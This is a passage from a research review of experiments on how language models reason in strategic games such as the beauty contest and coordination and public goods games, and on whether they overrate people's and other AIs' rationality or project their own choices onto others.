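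That conclusion compares models with people, not with the correct answer. Human players usually underestimate each other's rationality in this game, so a model that predicts more rational play could be right. Winning depends on how close a guess is to the winning number. The table estimates that number from the human average in the four scenarios with 18 players, and ignores the small effect of the model's own guess.

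| Opponents and fraction | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
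| Audience at game theory conferences, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 average guesses, 11 are below the winning number and 9 are above it. The models as a group therefore have no consistent bias here, but some individual models do. Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low every time. If its guesses were best replies, its forecasts of the group average were between 5 and 33 points too low, which means it overestimated how rational the other players were. GPT-4o mostly made the opposite mistake. On the same assumption, its forecasts were 14, 10 and 12 points too high in three scenarios and 4 points too low in the two-thirds game with Nagel's students.

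Guessing lower than people usually helped the models, whose average guess was closer to the winning number than the average human guess in 16 of the 20 cases. But only the closest of the 18 players wins, and about a quarter of Nagel's players in the two-thirds game guessed close to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's average guess of 16.2 was closer to the winning number than the typical person's, but it would still usually have lost to one of those players, and Llama 4 Maverick would almost never have won.

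Two of the scenarios were two-person games in which the lower number wins. Against first-year students, who averaged 35.6, the models averaged between 18.7 and 26.0, so they would have won more often than not. But the best guess was 0 against any opponent, and Alekseenko and colleagues found that none of the models identified it.

### Do newer models reason more deeply?

Larger models in the same family tend to guess lower. Alekseenko and colleagues also ran the scenarios on five older Llama models. In the two-thirds game with Nagel's students, the model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) averaged 53.0, the one with 70 billion averaged 34.1, and the one with 405 billion averaged 17.7. The researchers take this as a sign that the larger models are smarter, because their guesses are closer to the equilibrium. But the best guess for winning was 24.5, so on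 average the 70-billion model guessed too high and the 405-billion model too low.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers has a similar effect. Kader and Lee had six models each play an 11-player two-thirds beauty contest 100 times, and estimated how many steps of thinking their guesses reflected.

| Model | Trained to reason at length | Estimated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No | 0.9 |
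| GPT-4 | No | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | Yes | 4.0 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 4.4 |

Applying the same method to Nagel's players gave an estimate of 0, with a plausible range up to 1.1. That is well below the average of about 1.6 that Camerer and colleagues found across many data sets, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The gap is still large for the two models with the deepest reasoning. A level-4 player guesses 9.9, which would be about 15 points too low against Nagel's students.

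Language models do not always think further ahead than people, and how far ahead they think depends heavily on the model. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports beauty contests in which the agents reasoned at level 0 or 1, below the level of the human participants in earlier experiments.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results, from tests of 20 models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human data come from MobLab, a platform on which tens of thousands of people have played economic games. In one task, the models chose a number in the first round of a beauty contest, and the researchers compared the distribution of each model's guesses with that of the human guesses. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the model's guesses would have to move to match the human ones.

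If a model writes 0 every time, its distance equals the average human guess, because each 0 has to move up to a human guess. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5, the largest distance of any model, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.7. An average guess of 35.5 would be normal for people in this game, so all three models probably wrote 0 almost every time, when the winning number was around 24. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with distances of about 19, must have played differently.

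In another task, Huang and colleagues put the models into recorded beauty contests with people, showed them the averages from earlier rounds, and counted how often their next guess would have won. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. These rates are hard to judge without knowing the group sizes, since ten equally good players would each win about 10% of the time. Still, GPT-4.1 won twice as often as GPT-5.4, even though it is older and does not reason at length. Overrating the human players would explain this result, but a model could also lose by misjudging how quickly a group's guesses fall from one round to the next.

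### Could the models have memorised the game?

The two-thirds beauty contest appears in textbooks, lecture notes and newspaper articles, usually with the equilibrium of 0 and often with the steps 50, 33 and 22. A model may repeat an answer from its training data without working anything out, in which case its guess is weak evidence of what it expects of its opponents.

Kader and Lee's other versions of the game offer some evidence for this objection. Changing the fraction from two thirds to one half leaves the reasoning the same, but GPT-4's estimated depth fell from 2.4 steps to 0.6. When the fraction is four thirds, each step of reasoning leads to a higher number and the equilibrium is 100. In this version, the estimate for o1-preview dropped from 4.4 steps to just under 1, and the estimates for the other five models dropped to 0. All six had correctly answered questions about its rules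 and the best reply, so they had not misunderstood the game. Kader and Lee think the models have mostly seen versions in which each step leads to a lower number.

People do not do much better than the models at the four-thirds game. Kader and Lee's estimate for human players was 0.4 steps, and they cite an earlier experiment with a similar fraction where the estimate was 0. Because the human estimate was close to 0 for both fractions, the sign of memorisation is the size of the models' drop, not shallow play in this version alone.

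Kader and Lee also used a less famous game, in which two players each try to guess a multiple of the other's number. In one example, the first player picks from 100 to 900 and aims for half of the second player's number, while the second picks from 100 to 500 and aims for one and a half times the first player's number. A level-1 first player expects the middle of the other's range, 300, and writes 150. A level-1 second player expects 500 and aims for 750, but can write only 500. A level-2 first player expects the second player to write 500, and so writes 250. Repeating this reasoning leads to the equilibrium, where the first player writes 100 and the second writes 150.

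This game is better suited to inferring forecasts than the beauty contest because every forecast has a single best reply. Kader and Lee excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which almost always gave the wrong reply even when told the opponent's number. Most of the models' apparent advantage in the beauty contest disappeared in this game. Over 16 rounds, the estimated depth was 2.8 steps for o1-preview, 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.8 for people, 1.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are imprecise, and even the ranges for o1-preview and people overlap.

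Memorisation can't fully explain the models' guesses, though. Alekseenko and colleagues found that models changed their guesses when the description of their opponents changed, whereas a memorised number would have stayed the same. o1-preview also showed some depth of reasoning in the unfamiliar game. A reasonable reading is that familiarity makes the models guess lower in the two-thirds game than they would from reasoning alone, though nobody has measured by how much.

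### Playing is not the same as predicting

A low guess might not reflect a forecast of people, even if the model worked it out from scratch. Some models may treat the question as a test and give the equilibrium as the "correct" answer. The wording of the prompt can also make a guess harder to interpret. Alekseenko and colleagues told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had "the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". A model that follows this instruction has to imitate a student, so its guess combines a forecast of the other students with an idea of how well a student would respond to that forecast.

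Models' explanations of their guesses sometimes contain a forecast. In one answer, GPT-4o mini predicted that first-year students would choose numbers around 50, calculated that two thirds of this is about 33, noted that others might reason the same way, and chose 22. A researcher who saw only the 22 would infer a forecast of 33, but the written forecast started at 50. As with any stated forecast, it is uncertain whether the model acted on either number.

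A better test is to ask the model what people will do. Huang and colleagues had the model predict the full distribution of human answers in response to a single question, without asking it to play. The table gives the average distance from the real human answers across nine tasks from seven games, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Distance when the model plays | Distance when the model describes how people play |
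|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 9.7 |

For comparison, random variation between samples of people produces a distance of about 2.0. Every model in the table came much closer to human play when it described people than when it played, so its own moves were a poor guide to its predictions about people.

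GPT-5.6 Terra probably wrote 0 in nearly every beauty contest. If it had also forecast that everyone would write 0, its error in that game would have been 35.5. Its average error over the nine tasks was 6.9, so its average over the other eight would have had to be about 3.3, which is close to the limit set by random variation and better than any model managed overall. More likely, it expected people to write higher numbers and wrote 0 anyway, in which case its mistake was in the reply rather than the forecast.

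Part of the difference between the columns arises simply because many models give the same answer each time they play, and a single answer cannot match the range of answers people give. In the dictator game, where a player divides $100 with somebody who has no say, 11 of the 20 models had the same distance of 25.8, presumably because each always offered the same amount. A model that describes a whole distribution avoids this penalty even if it is wrong about the average. The answers may also have been in the models' training data, because the MobLab records have been public since 2024.

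These are the best data so far on how well current models forecast human play when asked directly, but they do not show whether the models overestimate people's rationality. The Wasserstein distance measures the size of a forecast's error but not its direction, so overestimates and underestimates can get the same score.

Huang and colleagues do report one error with a clear direction. When models predicted answers one person at a time, their predictions varied less than people's actual answers. Averaged over three tasks with games and six with personality surveys, the spread of predictions was 53% of the human spread for Claude Opus 5, 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older models' predictions about gambles also understated how much people differ.

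More capable models were also hardly better at predicting an individual player's choices. When given someone's earlier rounds in a beauty contest and asked to continue as that person, the general-purpose models all missed the next number by an average of 10.6 to 11.7 points. That range includes both Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

A model that underestimates how much people vary can appear to overestimate how rational they are. Suppose a tenth of a group misunderstands the beauty contest and averages 80, while everyone else averages 32. The group's average is 36.8 and the winning number is 24.5. A model that judges the typical player's reasoning correctly but overlooks the confused players forecasts an average of 32, which is almost 5 points too low, and chooses 21.3.

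## Do language models expect other AI systems to play differently from people?

Most recent language models guess far lower in the beauty contest when told that the other players are AI systems than when told they are people. If these guesses are best replies, the models expect other AI systems to reason more deeply than people do. That expectation is right on average, but it doesn't account for how much AI systems differ from one another.

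### Changing the description of the opponents

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three versions of the two-thirds game. The prompts differed only in whether they described the opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for a total of 4,200 answers.

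Kim found that 21 of the models distinguished between the opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Their average guess was 19.0 against humans, 5.4 against other AI models and 3.7 against models like themselves, so the words "like you" lowered the average slightly further. Twelve of the 21 had a median of exactly 0 against other AI models. The remaining seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, either ignored the description or responded to it inconsistently. The table gives the median guesses of eight models, and the first four are among the 21.

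| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found the same pattern in an 11-player beauty contest with five descriptions. The table shows the most common level of reasoning for each of their eight models, where "equilibrium" means the model went straight to 0.

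| Model | No description | People | Language models | Experts | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
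| DeepSeek V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

All eight models reasoned further against language models than against people. But three did not reach the equilibrium against language models, and some gave the reason that such models learn from human data. In several answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking expected most other language models to reason at level 3 or 4 and then reasoned one level higher.

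Three models guessed 0 when the prompt did not describe the opponents (first column), but stopped at level 2 or 4 when told the opponents were people. A guess of 0 in a test that doesn't mention people may therefore be only the textbook answer, not the model's forecast of how people would play. The same may be true of the GPT models that seem to have answered 0 in BehaviorBench.

### Can the models reply correctly to a forecast?

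Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested whether models respond well to their own forecasts by telling them, in three games, how many steps ahead their opponents reasoned.

The first was a beauty contest with unfamiliar numbers, so a model could not pass by remembering 33 and 22, the well-known guesses from the standard game. Players chose a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the target was nine tenths of the average. Random picks average about 5,006, so a level-1 player guesses 4,505 and a level-2 player guesses 4,054.

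In the second game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best reply to 11 is 20, so the chain starts again.

The researchers made up the third game, the unlabelled matrix game, to rule out memorisation. It has no story and no famous solution. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and both receive the number where the row and column meet.

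| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
| D | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
| E | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 |

A row player who expects K should choose B, which yields 77. A column player who expects B should choose O, which yields 84. The chain continues through E and M to A, where it stops because A and M are best replies to each other. A chain that starts from L goes through C, N, D and P to F. Each extra step of reasoning changes the right answer, so a model has to follow the chain to the correct depth.

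Most of the eight models found the best reply even when the opponent reasoned many steps ahead, and models trained to reason at length did clearly better than the others. Their success in the matrix game shows that they were not just repeating known solutions. In the beauty contest, accuracy often improved when the researchers accepted answers within 10% of the correct number instead of 5%, which is the evidence that the errors there came mainly from arithmetic. But each step in this version lowers the correct number by exactly 10%, so the wider margin also accepts a guess that is one step too deep, and some of the errors attributed to arithmetic could be miscounted steps.

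Xie and colleagues report that a newer model, GPT-5.4, was also better at using a forecast than at forming one. When they supplied the rules an opponent followed, the model calculated the opponent's probabilities almost exactly. It also made better choices when they gave it a correct forecast, but its own forecasts were less reliable.

These results make it more likely that a guess of 9 or 15 against AI opponents reflects a real forecast. A guess of 0 is harder to interpret. In the shekel game, where step-by-step reasoning goes in circles, some models stopped predicting the opponent's choice and cited the Nash equilibrium instead, and the words "AI models" may prompt the same shortcut in the beauty contest. The shortcut can be costly. In the shekel game's equilibrium, players choose randomly among the numbers from 15 to 20, with fixed probabilities. In one answer, o3-mini calculated this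 equilibrium, noted that every number in the range pays the same on average, and picked 15. An opponent who predicts that choice asks for 14 and receives 34 shekels, while the model gets 15.

### How accurate are the forecasts about other models?

Kim doesn't compare the guesses with a winning number, but the published averages are enough for a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that the opponents are the tested models, playing as they did when told to expect "other AI models".

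| AI opponents | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|
| The 21 models that told opponents apart | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The other seven models | 19.9 | 13.3 |
| All 28 models | 8.6 to 9.0 | 5.8 to 6.0 |

The last row is a range because Kim's summary gives an average of 5.39 for the 21 models, while the averages listed for each model have a mean of 4.9.

A model that guesses 0 as a best reply expects everyone else to guess 0. Against the 21 models, that forecast is about 5 points too low and the guess is less than 4 points too low, so the model overrates its opponents only slightly. If the seven weaker models also play, the forecast is about 9 points too low and the guess about 6.

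A model can lose the game even if its guess is only slightly off. If each model wrote its median guess against other AI models, those that write 0 would lose both among the 21 models and among all 28. Among the 21, the winning number would be 2.7, and GPT-4, the oldest of them, would win with a guess of 1. Among all 28, the winning number would be 5.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with a guess of 5.

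The models' forecasts about people were wrong by a similar amount. A guess of 20 implies a forecast of 30, which is about 7 points too low for Nagel's students and 7 points too high for the newspaper readers. The models were right to expect lower numbers from AI systems than from most groups of people, but other AI models are at least as mixed a group as humans.

In the "like you" version, a model's forecast can also be checked against its own answers, which show how a copy of it would play. Claude 3 Opus averaged 9.6. If that was a best reply, it implies a forecast of 14.4, almost 5 points higher than the average its copies would have produced. Any model that keeps answering above 0 makes the same mistake, because the best reply in this game is always lower than the forecast it is based on. The relation between copies matters differently in games of cooperation, where *Do LLMs Take Care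 of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

### Do lower guesses show self-awareness?

Kim calls the 21 models self-aware and concludes that they rank themselves above other AI systems, and other AI systems above humans. Kim counts a model as self-aware if it adjusts its strategy to the type of opponent in line with this ranking, and makes no claim about consciousness. The data support a narrower conclusion, that these models expect people and AI systems to play differently.

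A model can guess lower against AI systems than against people without being aware that it is an AI itself. It only needs an opinion about how AI systems play. The students tested by Barak and Costa-Gomes also guessed lower against AI systems, and they were human. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually guessed 22 in every version, may expect AI systems to play like people. That could be a poor forecast, but it is little evidence of what the model knows about itself.

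The drop for models "like you" has a simpler explanation than self-awareness. If everyone reasons exactly as you do, nobody can reason a step further than the others, which leaves only the equilibrium of 0. A player can work this out without knowing how they themselves would behave. The drop was also small, and the median did not change for 13 of the 21 models.

Kim's selection of the 21 models exaggerates how consistent the pattern is. To count as self-aware, a model had to guess lower against other AI models than against humans, and no higher against models like itself, so all 21 necessarily guessed lower against AI models. Two of the excluded models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also guessed significantly lower against AI models, but their guesses rose again in the "like you" version. Across all 28 models, adding "like you" to the prompt still lowered the average guess from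 8.6 to 7.5.

It is also unclear exactly how the opponents were described to the models. The prompts printed in the paper use "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section describes the opponents as "advanced" AI models. If the prompts included that word, the models had another reason to expect deep reasoning.

Tests give little evidence that language models can predict their own behaviour well. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things like misuse a tool or give in to a user who pushes back. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models seem to predict their own behaviour from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

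*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, although one other pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models do predict themselves better than they predict other models. But it also cites a study in which this was one case of a wider pattern, where models are better at predicting models more similar to themselves.

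### Can models predict particular other models?

A language model can't accurately forecast other AI systems from a general idea of "AI models" if those systems behave very differently. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five copies of the same model play a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A contributed token returned only 0.32 tokens to the agent who gave it, so each agent earned the most by keeping everything. Without communication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, Grok 3 in 16% of rounds and Qwen Plus in none.

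*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that 25 models differed widely in how much they cooperated but played more alike in competitive games. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted simple programs to the play of people and several models. The programs fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 predicted the other two models' play well but people's play poorly, and the program fitted to people predicted the models poorly. A forecaster who assumes all AI systems play alike would therefore do reasonably well in some competitive games and badly in games of cooperation.

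In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues told the agents that the others were humans, AI systems, a mixture or unknown. Five of the six models cooperated between 96% and 100% of the time under every description. The sixth, Qwen Plus, cooperated 96.5% of the time with supposed humans and 88.5% with unknown agents. Telling agents in mixed groups which model family each of the others belonged to made no difference. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that beliefs about opponents don't matter, but their experiment could hardly have detected an effect. The agents could talk to each other and elected a manager who could punish them, so cooperation was already close to 100%. Any contribution above zero also counted as cooperation, so a drop from 20 tokens to 1 would not have changed these rates.

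Coordination games test forecasts more directly, because players win by giving the same answer. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 to match each other's answers to 75 short prompts such as "A capital in Europe". GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the four other models per prompt. Some of these matches would have happened anyway, since models often give similar answers even when they aren't asked to match.

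In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes by also asking 16 models for any valid answer, with no reward for matching. Models agreed more often when matches were rewarded, even when paired with a different model, so they did take the other player's likely choice into account. But telling a model that it faced an identical copy or "another person" had little average effect on its success, though it changed what the model wrote about the other player. This may be reasonable, since "Paris" is a sensible answer to the question about capitals whether the partner is a person or a machine.

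Bargaining should depend more on who the opponent is. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, varied the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI system. Models differed from one another, but their behaviour was predictable from the stakes and the type of player. Some made offers that looked altruistic, yet their reasoning referred to the risk of rejection. Such offers imply that these models expected the other player to reject a smaller amount.

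None of these experiments asked one model to predict what another named model would do in a one-shot game and then checked the prediction. The crisis simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) come closer. In them, three models forecast each other's moves every turn, but they could also learn from their opponents' earlier moves.

### What do people expect from language models?

People also adjust their play when they face AI systems. In the three-person beauty contest by Barak and Costa-Gomes, 3 of the 72 students guessed 0 against people, and 11 did so against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while more than a third guessed higher, by 7 points on average.

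Six of the 11 students who wrote 0 against the models said the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize, and one of these four thought the models would at least cooperate with each other. Cooperation is an odd reason to choose 0, because the prize would be split equally if everyone chose the same number, whatever it was.

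With only three players, each player's own guess makes up a third of the average, so it has to be taken into account when working out what they expected from the others. If the students aimed exactly at the target, their average guess of 29 against people implies that they expected the two other students to average 51, and their average of 23 against the models implies that they expected the two models to average 40. Students actually averaged 29, and both models guessed 50. On this rough calculation, the students underrated each other, overrated the models and wrongly expected the models to guess lower than people. Kim's results suggest that newer models would have fitted the students' expectations much better, since GPT-5 almost always guessed 0 against other AI models, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo usually guessed 50.

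The evidence that people guess lower against AI systems is weaker than the averages suggest. All students played against people first, so some of the drop may come from having had more time to think about the game. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar games before the game against people. In those sessions, the difference in average guesses shrank from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%, but this rise was not statistically significant either.

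Expecting cooperation is more reasonable in other games. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Most of them played against GPT-5.2. When they could chat with it before playing, their rate of cooperation rose from 49% to 84%, about as high as with a human partner. But people tended to reciprocate a human partner's cooperation or defection, while they tended to cooperate with the AI whatever it did. GPT-5.2 started by cooperating and rarely defected first, so trusting it was usually justified.

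*Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited number of troops between several battlefields. People hardly changed their strategies when language models joined the opposition, and the paper suggests that they may have focused on the rules and treated the models' strategies much like human ones. Colonel Blotto lacks the single textbook answer that people can easily imagine a machine giving in the beauty contest, so even someone who thinks AI systems are highly rational would struggle to predict where they will send their troops.

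## Do language models assume that others will choose as they would?

The evidence that language models project their own choices onto people is weak. In an early test, models rated an option as somewhat more popular after researchers assigned it to them, but this may not be projection. Newer models describe people as playing quite differently from how the models play. Projection is a greater risk when the other player is an AI system, because models tend to overestimate how similar they are to one another.

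### When is projection an error?

Someone who knows little about the other players can ask "What would I do?" and use the answer as a forecast. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this is often sound. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his argument with an urn of 100 chips, some red and some blue. Every number of blue chips from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so the best first estimate is that half the chips are blue.

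Now suppose you draw one blue chip. A mostly blue urn was more likely to produce it, so each possible urn becomes more or less probable in proportion to its share of blue chips. The probability of an urn with 80 blue chips rises from about 1.0% to 1.6%, and that of an all-red urn falls to zero. Averaged over all the possible urns, the expected share of blue chips is now 67%. For large populations, a short formula gives the same result, where n is the number of draws and k is the number of blue chips among them:

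expected share = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The same reasoning applies to a choice between A and B. If you choose A and have no idea how common each choice is, you have one observation, which is your own choice. You should then expect two thirds of people to choose A, because (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3. Someone who chose B should expect only one third to choose A. The two estimates differ by 33 percentage points, but neither person has reasoned badly. Ross and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap, 29 points, in the sandwich-board study.

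Dawes (1999) later noted that researchers call such an inference from a single observation a "false consensus effect" when the observation is of oneself. One observation of somebody else would support the same inference.

The argument assumes that you know nothing else about the group. If you have seen n other people choose, your own choice is one observation among n + 1, and the justified gap shrinks to 1/(n + 3). That is 25 percentage points after one other person, 17 after three and 4 after twenty. The argument also assumes that your choice is a fair sample of the group's choices. A language model's choice is evidence about people only to the extent that training has made it choose as they do.

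### A stricter test

Since a gap between two groups doesn't prove bias, Krueger and Clement compare each estimate with the true percentage. They then correlate each person's own answers to many questions with the errors in that person's estimates. People who project exactly as far as the evidence justifies will overestimate some of the views they share and underestimate others, so on average their errors won't correlate with their own answers. A positive correlation means that the person projects too far, which Krueger and Clement call the "truly false consensus effect".

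In their example, a filmgoer likes actors A, B and C but not D. The table compares two sets of estimates this person might give.

| Actor | People who like the actor | Filmgoer's view | Bold estimate (error) | Cautious estimate (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | likes | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| B | 70% | likes | 80% (+10) | 60% (−10) |
| C | 30% | likes | 80% (+50) | 60% (+30) |
| D | 30% | dislikes | 20% (−10) | 40% (+10) |

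The filmgoer projects in both sets of estimates, since they expect A, B and C to be more popular than D. But the filmgoer's views correlate with the errors at +0.66 for the bold estimates and −0.17 for the cautious ones, so the filmgoer projects too much only in the bold estimates.

Krueger and Clement had 122 students agree or disagree with 40 statements such as "I like poetry" and estimate how many adults would agree. The average correlation was +0.16. Neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate reduced it. Yet the students would have done worse without projection. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, and this fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers.

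In another experiment, 222 students imagined the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. At first, those who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused, well within Dawes's 33 points. The students then imagined meeting one participant who had agreed, then three, then twenty. After twenty, the gap was still 15 points, although Krueger and Clement calculate that less than 5 was justified. The students gave their own choice too much weight once they had much better evidence.

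### False consensus in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B four everyday stories from Ross and colleagues. The choices in the stories are whether to write a term paper alone or in a group, whether to let a supermarket use a filmed comment in a commercial, whether to pay or contest a speeding ticket, and how to vote on a space programme. Each model played 40 student characters, half Korean and half American.

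When the characters could choose freely, all 40 chose the same option in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and story, so there were no characters who had chosen the other option to compare them with. Choi and colleagues therefore wrote a choice into the conversation as if the model had made it, and asked the model what percentage of its peers would choose each option. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate for an option was when the conversation showed it choosing that option than when it showed it choosing the other.

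| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Speeding ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Each model showed a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories, although one of these gaps was only one point. Twelve of the 16 gaps were smaller than the human gap for the same story, and only one exceeded Dawes's 33 points. The models could still be biased, because they were trained on a great deal of text about people and should need their own choice less to predict others than somebody who knows nothing about them.

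Assigning the choice makes the result much harder to interpret. My own choice is evidence about what other people will choose, because whatever persuaded me may persuade them too, but I should ignore a choice that an experimenter made for me. However, the models may have had no indication that the choice was assigned. They were given a conversation in which a student picked an option, and a model or a human reader could reasonably infer from it that the option was fairly popular with students, without projecting their own choice onto others.

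Newer models might not accept an assigned choice as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that when the researcher inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model disowned it as an accident.

Another part of the experiment suggests that the models' estimates depended more on the arguments they had just read than on the choice they had supposedly made. When Choi and colleagues added arguments for the option that the model had supposedly rejected, the gap in the supermarket story reversed for all four models. Claude's went from 25.5 points to −29.5, and Mixtral's from 40.5 to −33.0.

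The free choices allow a rough check on whether the models predicted that people would choose as they did. In 12 combinations, all 40 characters chose the same option. In nine of these, when the model was assigned that option, it estimated that 60% to 70% of its peers would choose it too. The other three all involved the speeding ticket. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral always contested the ticket when free to choose, but estimated that between 57% and 70% of their peers would pay the fine. So the models usually predicted that a majority would make the same choice, but never that nearly everyone would, although their own choices were unanimous.

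Choi and colleagues say in a footnote that they also found the effect with free choices, but only four of the 16 combinations had characters on both sides.

### Do newer models project onto people?

Some results suggest that newer models do not simply assume others will choose as they would. When Huang and colleagues asked models from 2026 to describe how people play economic games, the descriptions were much closer to real human play than the models' own moves were. A model that assumed people play as it does would have been equally far off in both tasks.

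The models could still project a little, describing people as more like the models than they really are. Krueger and Clement's test could detect this. A researcher would have a model make many choices, ask it how many people would make each one, and check whether it tends to overestimate how many people choose as it does.

*AI Arms and Influence* reports projection by recent models in simulated nuclear crises against other language models. How inaccurate projection is between AI systems depends on the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. If each of these two expected the other to cooperate as often as it does itself, both forecasts would be wrong by 70 percentage points, with GPT-5 Nano's too low and Claude's too high.

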